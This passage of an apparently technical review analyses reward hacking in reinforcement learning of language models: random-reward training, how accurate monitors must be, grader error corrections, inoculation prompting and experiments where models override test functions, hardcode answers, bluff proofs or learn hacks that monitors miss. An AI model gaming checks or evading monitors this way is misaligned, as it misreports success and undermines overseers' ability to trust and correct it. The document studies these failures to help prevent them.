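The programs that failed the extra tests had one small advantage. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training in those groups pushed the model only towards such programs. Zhang could not detect any growth in them as a result, but a slow effect remains possible because the experiment used five seeds and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment also provides little evidence about exploits that receive more reward than honest work, since most of these errors received exactly the same reward.

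Whether a rare behaviour spreads can also depend on what usually accompanies it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. Less common phrases could still spread if they tended to occur in correct solutions, because training rewarded those solutions anyway. Those that tended to occur in wrong solutions usually became rarer, even though the grader rewarded them. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene variant spreads because it lies close to a useful one. An exploit with a small advantage of its own may spread quickly if it usually accompanies good work, and averaging over many samples would not cancel that effect as it cancels noise.

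### Training on random rewards

Researchers can isolate the effects of noise by assigning rewards at random, for example with a coin toss for each attempt. Every behaviour then has the same expected reward, so Δ is zero, and Rad and colleagues' equations predict drift but no systematic change.

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when training rewarded correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a more recent competition, most of the gain disappeared.

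*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found that a version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained very little. Using the official chat format sharply lowered the base model's score. The starting accuracy, and so the apparent gain, depends a good deal on how the experimenter writes the prompt.

Shao and colleagues proposed one of three competing explanations, the clipping of large updates. With a limit of 20%, an output with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping may therefore cut off lucky gains more often for rare outputs than for common ones, which would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. The Qwen model already tended to solve problems by writing code-like reasoning.

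*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead proposed that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questioned whether clipping carries any useful signal. It argued that stronger models improve because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. It also pointed to other experiments in which random rewards helped inconsistently or reduced accuracy.

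The most recent experiments cast doubt on all three. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, an openly documented language model. The arithmetic problems were newly generated, so memorized test answers cannot fully explain the gains. One checkpoint began at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over 500 steps. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Among twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training, this one had the largest average gain. Only three gained more than 10 points, and the worst lost 11.8.

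Mao and colleagues then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With responses written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was identical for both models, so it cannot explain the difference.

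Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model can already produce, and that random updates sometimes reinforce it. They don't know the exact mechanism, and acknowledge that the model might only be learning to produce answers more reliably.

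Some of the average gain may also come from random drift, because a model at 13.5% accuracy has far more room to rise than to fall. If chance raised its log-odds by 3 in half the runs and lowered them by 3 in the rest, accuracy would end at about 76% or 0.8%, and the average would rise by 25 points without any push in either direction. The less successful runs apparently didn't fall that far, so symmetric drift can't explain all of the gain.

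A behaviour that was already likely can become much more common in 500 steps even when the reward doesn't favour it, but with a step size of 0.23, an advantage of 0.005 would raise a behaviour's log-odds by at most 0.14 over the same number of steps. An experimenter who sees an exploit spread therefore needs a control run with random rewards, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, and several seeds for both the original and control runs, before attributing the change to the reward gap.

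## How accurate oversight must be

Developers can shrink the reward gap δ by adding a monitor that looks for exploits and lowers the reward of any attempt it flags. The monitor may be a person, another language model, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The monitor only has to catch enough exploits that exploiting earns less reward on average than honest work.

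### The break-even detection rate

Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability a and earns 1 when it does. An exploit earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −c if the monitor detects it, which happens with probability d. The exploit's expected reward is

(1 − d) − dc = 1 − d(1 + c)

so the exploit loses to honest work when

d > (1 − a)/(1 + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even detection rate:

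| Honest pass rate a | Detected exploit earns 0 (c = 0) | Earns −1 (c = 1) | Earns −3 (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 17.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last row describes the faulty median test, which an agent that follows its instructions never passes. If a detected exploit earns nothing, even perfect detection only makes exploiting tie with following instructions. If a detected exploit instead receives a penalty as large as the reward, catching slightly more than half of exploits is enough to make exploiting earn less on average.

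Monitors also flag honest work. Let h be the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags, and suppose it subtracts 1 + c from every flagged attempt, whether or not the attempt passed. Honest work then earns a − h(1 + c), and the condition becomes

d − h > (1 − a)/(1 + c)

The left-hand side is Youden's index, J, which is the monitor's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. With a = 0.3 and c = 1, a monitor that flags 10% of honest attempts must detect 45% of exploits instead of 35%.

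Accuracy, the share of all attempts that the monitor labels correctly, is a poor substitute for J. If one attempt in 10,000 contains an exploit, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, but its J is zero.

A KL penalty slightly lowers the accuracy the monitor needs. With β = 0.01, an exploit that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 needs a reward gap of about 0.09 to reach a majority, so with c = 0 the monitor's J can be about nine points lower than it would have to be without the penalty.

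Increasing c seems to solve the problem, since the break-even value of J falls towards zero. But false alarms then make honest work expensive as well. A model can also submit something blank or trivial, which earns 0 if the monitor ignores it. Honest attempts beat that option only if a > h(1 + c). A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if

h/d < a

If the monitor detects 90% of exploits, it can flag up to 27% of honest attempts on tasks that the model solves 30% of the time. On tasks that the model solves 5% of the time, the limit is 4.5%.

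### Why harder tasks need better detection

Without monitoring, an exploit that always works gains 1 − a over honest work, so the gain is small on tasks the model can already do and large on tasks it can't. Detection may also get worse as tasks get harder. Rad and colleagues expect software tests to cover less of what matters on difficult problems, partly because models increasingly write the tests.

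The average difficulty of the training tasks can hide this. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a monitor detects 70% of exploits without false alarms. With c = 0, an exploit earns 0.3 on average. This is less than the average honest reward of 0.5, so the monitor looks accurate enough. But a model that can tell which tasks are hard earns more by exploiting those, where honest work earns only 0.1.

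The reward for an exploit should be compared with what the model can earn by answering honestly, not with the reward for a correct answer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to answer patients' medical questions. Each question included the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues call agreeing with the patient suboptimal because a correct answer earns more. But a model that always agreed would average 0.75, so honest answers would have to be right 75% of the time to earn as much. The untrained model answered the standard training questions correctly only about 25% of the time.

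### When grading errors are random

Rad and colleagues ask how many random errors a grader can make before training stops improving a model. J is again the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones has J = 0.7, so a correct answer receives 0.7 more reward on average than an incorrect one.

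In their equations for GRPO, the share p of incorrect answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Above zero, incorrect answers die out. At zero, their share only drifts, and below zero they take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast training reaches its destination but not what the destination is, provided J is positive.

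One equation in their paper appears to be inverted. It makes the ratio of the speed with errors to the speed without errors proportional to 1/J, so training would be faster with a worse grader. In the rate equation above, the ratio is proportional to J if σ stays the same. Their example agrees with the rate equation, since they estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

Even that estimate holds only in the middle of training, because errors also change σ. If the grader misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of incorrect ones, J is 0.5. Compared with a perfect grader, training then runs at exactly half speed when half the answers are wrong, but almost nine times slower when only 1% are wrong. At that stage, random errors keep the rewards varied, so group normalization doesn't enlarge the few remaining differences as it does with a perfect grader.

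To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of a test suite. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
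| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The change in direction near J = 0 is clear. Training with a slightly misleading grader destroyed nearly all the model's ability, although overlong answers, which automatically scored zero, may have contributed. The claim that the runs would eventually reach the same accuracy has less support, because their accuracies were still far apart when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

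The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ in accuracy, which was lower with the grader that never rejected correct work. Rad and colleagues' rate equation explains this order. When 85% of answers are wrong, accepting many incorrect answers makes the rewards about twice as variable as rejecting many correct ones does, so learning is about half as fast. The advantage reverses once most answers are right, but these models never reached that point. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to their result that errors disappear faster late in training if the grader never rejects correct work, but that result would imply the opposite order.

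### How an accurate grader can favour one exploit

Rad and colleagues' grader is equally likely to accept any incorrect answer. Real graders repeat particular mistakes, and a model can learn to produce the answers that trigger them.

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.93. Suppose also that the grader always accepts one kind of incorrect answer, which makes up 1% of all incorrect answers and so half of those it accepts. For that kind alone, J is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05. Training therefore favours a model that always gives this kind of answer over one that always answers correctly, and by a larger margin over one that tries to answer correctly but sometimes fails.

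The overall J also falls during training, although the grader stays the same. Once half of the model's incorrect answers are of the favoured kind, the grader accepts about half of all incorrect answers, and J falls to about 0.44. An audit of the untrained model's answers would therefore overstate how well the grader performs later. The judge in the experiment Gupta and Joshi describe made this kind of error by accepting empty answers.

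The same applies to monitors. With enough training, the detection rate that matters is the lowest one among the exploits that the model can find. Suppose a monitor detects nine kinds of exploit 99% of the time and a tenth kind 10% of the time. Its average detection rate across the ten kinds is 90%, well above the 70% needed when a = 0.3 and c = 0. But the tenth exploit earns 0.9, while honest work earns 0.3 and the other exploits earn 0.01, so the tenth grows fastest once it appears.

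Developers can measure the detection rate for a known exploit by planting examples and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 80 of 100, the standard error is four percentage points, which is small enough to compare the rate with most break-even rates. Developers can't plant examples of an exploit that nobody has thought of, so they can't measure its detection rate this way.

### Correcting the rewards for known error rates

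If developers know how often a grader errs, they can adjust its rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two methods. They write ρ0 for the rate of accepting incorrect answers and ρ1 for the rate of rejecting correct ones, so that J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. The "backward" correction replaces each reward by

(reward − ρ0)/J

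With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The smaller J is, the more dividing by J increases random variation in the rewards.

The "forward" correction avoids the division. It multiplies updates from rejected answers by ρ1 − 1 and updates from accepted answers by ρ1. These weights average zero for correct answers and −J for incorrect ones, so the expected update points in the right direction. The forward correction requires only ρ1, which Cai and colleagues estimate by using a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. In their experiments on mathematics, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward version was more stable when errors were frequent.

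Group normalization removes any constant shift or scaling, so it would cancel the backward correction completely. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalization.

The corrections assume that errors do not depend on an answer's content, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often do. They cite earlier work in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. The backward correction increases the advantage of such an exploit. If the grader always accepts the exploit, its reward in the example above rises from 1 to 1.29, while the reward of a model that always answers correctly rises from 0.8 to 1, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.29.

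### When a small average error allows a large loss

Training can make a negligible average error matter by changing how often the model produces the outputs that the grader misjudges. Let e be the error in an output's reward, and let w be the number of times more likely the trained model is to produce that output than the reference model. The average error under the trained model equals the average of w × e under the reference model, which can't exceed

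√(average of w²) × √(average of e²)

with both averages taken under the reference model. Take an exploit that the reference model produces once in 10,000 attempts and that earns 1 when it deserves 0. If the grader is otherwise perfect, the second factor is 0.01. A model that always exploits has w = 10,000 on the exploit, which makes the first factor 100, so the limit is 1. This is a complete loss, from a grader that was right 9,999 times in 10,000. If training raises the exploit only to 1% of attempts, the first factor is about 1.4 and the limit is 0.014.

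Keeping the trained model near the reference model therefore limits the damage from errors nobody has found. According to the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, optimizing the faulty reward together with a term that keeps the policy close to the reference can provably increase the true reward, even if developers can't measure it. The speaker reports that this form of regularization outperformed existing ones in tests. However, a model that must stay close to the reference also has less room to learn new skills.

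### Training against monitors of known accuracy

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, tests monitors on an exploit whose presence the researchers could check exactly. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to programming problems, and a function called run_tests graded them. The model could define its own run_tests, which replaced the real one and let wrong code pass. After 200 training steps without a monitor, the model did this in 79% of its test answers.

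The researchers then set the penalty for a flagged attempt equal to the reward for a correct solution, so c was 0. They simulated less accurate monitors by flipping labels at random, which gives J = 0.8 at 90% accuracy and J = 0.4 at 70%. They also tried a probe and a judge based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, with three runs per setting.

| Monitor used for penalties | Accuracy | Hacking after training |
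|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | 100% | about 0% |
| Simulated errors | 90% | 15% on average, with one of three runs hacking |
| Probe | 80% during training | 0% |
| Simulated errors | 70% | below 20% in every run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge | about 50% during training | below 20% in every run |

The entries "below 20%" are inferred from the researchers' report that only one penalty run exceeded that level, which must be the run with the 90% monitor. They found no significant relationship between monitor accuracy and hacking. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40% to 60%, so three runs per setting are too few to show how hacking changes with accuracy. Models trained with more accurate monitors did end up better at programming, as expected if false alarms discourage honest work.

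The judge's low accuracy is misleading. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so its errors must have been mostly false alarms. While hacks are rare, 50% accuracy means flagging about half of honest attempts, which puts J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) near 0.4.

A J of 0.4 should not have been enough. The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, so with c = 0 the break-even value was 0.8. One possible explanation is that the runs were too short. A monitor with J = 0.4 halves the initial gap, from 0.8 to 0.4, which should roughly double the time the exploit takes to spread. Without a monitor, the exploit took over after 80 to 100 steps, so with this monitor it might have taken over if the runs had continued past 200 steps.

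The failure with the 90% monitor shows how averages can mislead. Responses in the correct format earned 0.5, passing the tests added 3, and flagged responses lost 3, so an exploit averaged 0.8. Wong and colleagues' later paper compares this with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem, assuming a 35% success rate. (The 1.25 figure requires false alarms on 10% of all honest attempts, although the paper mentions them only for correct ones.) But on a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, which is less than the exploit earns. *Steering RL Training* attributes the takeover to this difference and suggests raising the penalty to 4, which would reduce the exploit's average to −0.1. Allowing for false alarms on failed attempts, any penalty above 3.75 would make the exploit earn less on average than an honest attempt, even on problems the model can't solve.

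### Results from longer runs

The later paper by Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setting and extended the programming runs to 400 steps. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, suppressed hacking at least as well as a real probe and a real judge with equal or higher measured accuracy. Most runs with the real monitors still ended in hacking.

The break-even formula predicts part of this failure. On held-out examples, the probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest answers, so its J was 0.41. The judge, a much larger Qwen model, caught 67% and flagged 3.5%, for a J of 0.64. Both fell short of the break-even value, which was 0.8 at the initial success rate and still 0.65 at a success rate of 35%. The models also learned to write hacks that the monitors missed, which would not have been possible if the monitors' errors were random. The actual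 detection rates therefore fell further during training.

The size of the penalty also had the expected effects. A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution failed to reduce hacking, because a hack that the monitor caught still kept half of that reward, more than the average honest attempt earned. When the penalty was twice the reward and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag. One model replied with a program that printed "Hello, world!". This is the blank-answer problem from the break-even calculation. Most of the penalties before one such collapse were false alarms.

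Wong and colleagues compared training sets on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Hacking was less frequent on the easier sets, both with and without monitors, as expected from their higher *a*. Without monitors, the share of runs that hacked fell from 100% on the hardest set to 60% on the easiest.

Developers can also screen training data by discarding flagged attempts instead of penalizing them. Screening removes some of the updates that reinforce an exploit, but any exploit that gets through still earns full reward, which is more than honest work earns. Screening should therefore slow an exploit more than it reverses it. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Even screening with exact labels failed in four of ten runs in the later study. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if its code was wrong, so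 answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training. Training on those answers reinforced the habit of replacing tests, and nothing penalized the habit when the code was wrong.

On the medical questions, combining a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier questions reduced hacking by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The researchers already knew about the exploits in all these experiments, and the results come from a single small model.

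### Permitting the behaviour that earns reward

Inoculation prompting closes the reward gap without better detection by permitting or requesting the exploit in the training instructions. Developers remove that instruction before using the model, and ideally the model then stops exploiting.

The benefit depends on how many of the grader's errors the instruction covers. Suppose exploits earn the same extra reward on every task where they work. If the instruction leads an instruction-following model to exploit only 90% of those tasks, Δ falls tenfold, but the pressure from the other 10% remains. Even if Δ is zero, starting probabilities, inductive bias and drift influence which model results from training.

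*Steering RL Training* compared several instructions for the programming task. One told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests. Another asked it to look for loopholes as part of an evaluation of the training environment, and a third explained how to replace the grading function. Nearly all runs hacked during training, as intended. After the researchers removed the instructions, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost as much as they could. The combination that best prevented hacking after removal, an order to pass the tests plus an explanation of the loophole, also reduced programming performance the most. One likely reason is that a model that hacks throughout training gets less reward for learning to solve the problems.

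The wide variation suggests that some models learned to hack when told to, while others learned to hack regardless of instructions. Both kinds earn the same reward while the instruction is present, so reward in those episodes can't distinguish them. Explaining the loophole also requires developers to know about it, in which case they could often fix the grader instead. A general instruction can cover exploits that nobody has identified, but developers can't be sure that the model will read it as permission for each one.

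*Steering RL Training* also cites more favourable results. Researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic found that inoculation reduced hacking in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on example answers, though its effectiveness varied a good deal between prompts. Anthropic used the method in reinforcement learning on a larger model and found that hacking in training no longer led to broader misbehaviour, but did not measure whether the hacking itself stopped after training. An instruction might therefore prevent a model from becoming a general reward-seeker but still leave it with a habit of replacing tests.

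## Experiments on how fast training amplifies rare exploits

For an exploit that initially appears in one of every 10,000 attempts, the replicator and ordinary-gradient formulas give step counts for reaching a majority of attempts that differ about a thousandfold. Experimenters could choose between the formulas by starting similar exploits at different frequencies and measuring how quickly each one spreads, but few published runs allow that comparison.

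### Timing exploits that start at different rates

The most useful figures come from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by Prime Intellect, which hosts training runs. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write stories about an ancient forest. The exploit was to include a particular word, different in each run, which earned a bonus although the prompt never mentioned it. Every episode offered the bonus, so f was 1, but the post does not give its size. Each run had 100 steps and a batch size of 128.

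Both growth formulas contain one unknown, the product ηΔ. Fitting that product to the run with the word "midnight" gives predictions for the other words. The table also includes Rad and colleagues' formula for a group-normalized gradient when only the exploit makes rewards vary. Under that formula, the number of steps grows roughly as the inverse square root of the starting rate.

| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | Replicator | Group-normalized gradient | Ordinary gradient |
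|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Midnight (fitted) | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 100 (reached 47.7%) | 28 | 58 | 165 |

Log-odds rose by about 0.23 per step for "midnight", 0.12 for "ocean" and 0.06 for "Tuesday". Rarer words therefore grew more slowly than the replicator formula predicts, since it gives the same rate for every run, but faster than the ordinary gradient predicts. The group-normalized formula comes closest overall, though Prime Intellect doesn't say whether its training divided rewards by their spread. If the optimizer was Adam, that could also have made the rare words grow faster, because Adam enlarges small gradients when little else is driving the update.

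The starting rates are very uncertain. All of them are multiples of one in 640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. One hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. The company also seems to have done only one run per word. At a rate of 0.16%, only about one in five batches of 128 contains the word, so chance in the early samples could have changed the timing a good deal.

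Prime Intellect's figures suggest that the relationship between starting rate and time steepens below 1%, though Prime Intellect describes it as flattening. Each halving of the starting rate added about 3 steps between 7.81% and 1.56%, but the halving from 0.31% to 0.16% added at least 55.

The company also concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. The experiment supports this only for starting rates of about one in 600 or more, and the formulas' predictions quickly diverge below that. If each formula is fitted to the "Tuesday" run, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 would need about 150 steps under replicator dynamics, 400 under the group-normalized formula and 1,500 under the ordinary gradient. An exploit that starts at one in a million would need about 220, 4,000 and 150,000.

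Growth through related behaviour may also have contributed. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, because copper objects fit easily into a forest story.

### Why the same exploit spreads at different speeds

In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the bonus word ("silver") and the prompt the same and changed only how it scored the rest of the task, which was to follow nine formatting rules. "Silver" appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps when the model got credit only for passing every rule, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, 58 when the score was the average over all the rules, and 77 when it was the average over seven. The company argues that the bonus drives training when the model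 can't improve its score on the task itself, either because the task is too hard or because the model already does it perfectly.

This seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that models hack less when they can solve more of the problems. The results probably differ because the exploits earn reward in different ways. Using the word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the task reward, so even a model that follows every rule gains from it. Tampering with a test replaces solving the problem, so it has no reward advantage on problems the model can already solve.

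*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded exploit frequency at every step of 325 training runs. The runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, usually with 256 attempts per step and a KL weight of 0.001. In 305 of the runs, the model could tamper with the tests, much as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, and successful tampering earned the same reward as a correct solution. Every problem was exploitable, and the reward gap was one minus the honest pass rate.

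Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the grader. A higher starting rate of exploits did not always lead to an earlier onset. The timing also depended on several settings that do not affect the grader's errors.

One of these is the learning rate. At less than half the usual learning rate, the median run apparently never reached 50%. Deng and colleagues don't say so directly, but they set the onset of runs that never reach 50% to the end of training, which would explain why two methods of predicting the median onset both had exactly zero error at this setting. The result fits the formulas, in which halving the step size doubles the time.

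More attempts per problem could make the onset earlier because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Group normalization also gives a lone success in a group of n attempts an advantage of √(n − 1), so the average push towards a rare exploit is proportional to √(n − 1) if nothing else varies. Going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem roughly doubles this push.

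The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues chose four orderings that they expected to delay hacking, and with these it began 97% later on average than with four more conventional orderings. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because this left the hard problems, on which honest attempts rarely compete with the exploit, until the end. Over the full set of problems, f and the starting reward gap were the same in every ordering, so Δ alone could not have predicted the nearly twofold difference in timing.

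Chance also had a large effect on onset. When the ten runs in each setting were split into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for one ordering. A simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model had a smaller error, predicting the larger model's median onset to within 11%. The simulator tracks the log-odds of exploiting each problem and estimates from data how a success on one problem affects the others. Its accuracy suggests that the growth of exploits follows regular patterns across model sizes, at least for one set of problems and one loophole.

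A rare exploit can spread even when another is more common at the start. In another 20 runs, attempts only had to pass a few example tests shown in the prompt to earn the reward. Early on, most attempts that passed only these tests were genuine but flawed solutions. Hardcoded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

### What a gap of a few percent can do

In most of these experiments the exploit earns far more than honest work. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested much smaller gaps. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model a list of facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. When it did not, the model could say so and list everything that did follow, which a checker could verify. The exploit, which they call a bluff, was to claim without proof that the conclusion followed and receive a fixed reward. A successful honest answer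 earned more than a bluff, but honest answers sometimes contained mistakes. By adjusting the rewards, they could set how much honest attempts earned on average compared with bluffs.

They also ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Improving at the task then brought no extra reward, so the gap stayed fixed throughout training.

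When honest attempts earned 95% as much as bluffs, honesty collapsed in all four control runs, even though about 99% of the model's answers to these problems had been honest before training. With the real checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs but recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. By then the model's success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, so honest attempts earned 6% to 7% more than bluffs. A 5% gap was therefore enough to make honesty collapse if it lasted, but the model could close it by getting better at honest work.

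On harder problems, where honest attempts earned 92% as much as bluffs, the model improved too late to stop bluffing from spreading. It bluffed on about 6% of problems before training, 49% to 63% by step 20 and 85% to 96% by step 40. The log-odds of bluffing rose by roughly 0.15 per step over the first 20 steps and 0.11 over the next 20. This nearly steady rise does not support the replicator formula, because the reward gap was shrinking and had reversed by step 40. The bluffing rates also count only the model's most likely answer to each problem, which can change abruptly when the underlying probability changes only a little. By step 160, bluffing had fallen to between 53% and 80%, compared with at least 99.8% in the control runs.

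Other training problems also contributed to this rapid growth. On those problems the conclusion did follow, so the model learned to say that it did, and it began saying so on problems where this was false. Honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering, even when honest attempts earned 7% or 25% more than bluffs. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate from the model's gradients that honest attempts would have had to earn about 3.7 times as much as bluffs for the first training step to favour honesty. The speed of the collapse is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a 5% gap would act alone.

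This carry-over was large in a similar experiment on finding bugs in programs, where honest attempts initially earned 25% more than bluffs. After ten steps, the model reported 26% of buggy programs as buggy when training included correct programs, and 92% when it didn't. By step 30, though, the model trained without correct programs was calling every correct program buggy.

Close to the break-even point, the outcome depended partly on luck. When honest attempts earned 93% as much as bluffs, honest behavior survived in one of two runs. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated bluffs spreading while honest skill improved, and the simulation gave honest behavior a 15% to 59% chance of surviving in these runs. For the harder problems, where honest attempts earned 92% as much as bluffs, they recorded beforehand a predicted chance of 4% to 13% per run, and honest behavior survived in none of the three runs.

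They trained without group normalization, which divides rewards by each group's spread. They calculate that on the easier problems, normalization would let honesty persist until honest attempts earned only 77% as much as bluffs. A group in which every honest attempt succeeds has very little spread, so dividing by it enlarges the lead of honest attempts there. Group normalization can therefore change which behavior training favors when the average reward advantage is small, as well as how fast training shifts toward it.

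### Exploits that fade or never spread

An exploit may also become less common before it takes over. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models tried to tamper with tests for about the first ten steps, but failed. They returned to honest solutions until about step 25, when they found a version that worked, and successful hacking then dominated the rest of training. The reward gap was negative while the exploit failed and positive once it succeeded, so no single growth rate can describe how the exploit's frequency changed. Mallen and Shlegeris worried that early penalties might stop a model from ever trying a subtler version of an exploit, but these models returned to hacking after only about 15 steps.

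*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they could either find the right expression or edit the files that defined and checked the puzzle. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to edit the files. The other six never did, and they got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples contained exploits, because the stronger model had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The hacking rate still began near zero, but several models learned to hack within 100 steps. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters eventually hacked in 85% of sampled attempts.

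When the researchers removed the roughly 190 exploit examples and repeated the reinforcement learning on the Qwen model, hacking stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. The grader's errors were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Evidently, a small change in the starting probability of hacking can decide the outcome when honest skill is also improving.

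Starting probability isn't always enough for hacking to take over. After the same fine-tuning on contaminated examples, Llama 3.1 8B barely hacked at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a further test, 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples contained exploits. One model reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three cases, sooner with more contamination. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model levelled off at 19% with the lowest contamination and at around half with the other two. Without a KL penalty, the two-behaviour formulas predict that all three runs eventually reach 100%. A penalty could produce different end points because it preserves differences in starting log-odds, but the model might also have become so good at the puzzles that cheating no longer earned more reward.

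Larger models can find exploits without such seeding. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable programming tasks, with no KL penalty and no prior training on descriptions of exploits. Both models learned to hack, but GPT-OSS found its first exploits fairly easily, while Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack and never found an exploit in one of the environments. The researchers also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, so its lower starting tendency may not fully explain the difference.

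One group of tasks checked answers in many different ways, so no single exploit should have worked on all of them, but both models found one that did. It had not become the main exploit by the end of training, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run. An exploit that earns reward on every task can still remain uncommon if the model finds it late in training or if other exploits already work well.

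Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude models to find exploits without help from prompts or documents. Its 2025 study of production programming environments first taught the model about exploits through documents. Such a study can show what happens once a model can readily find an exploit, but not how long ordinary training would take to find one.

### The main runs compared

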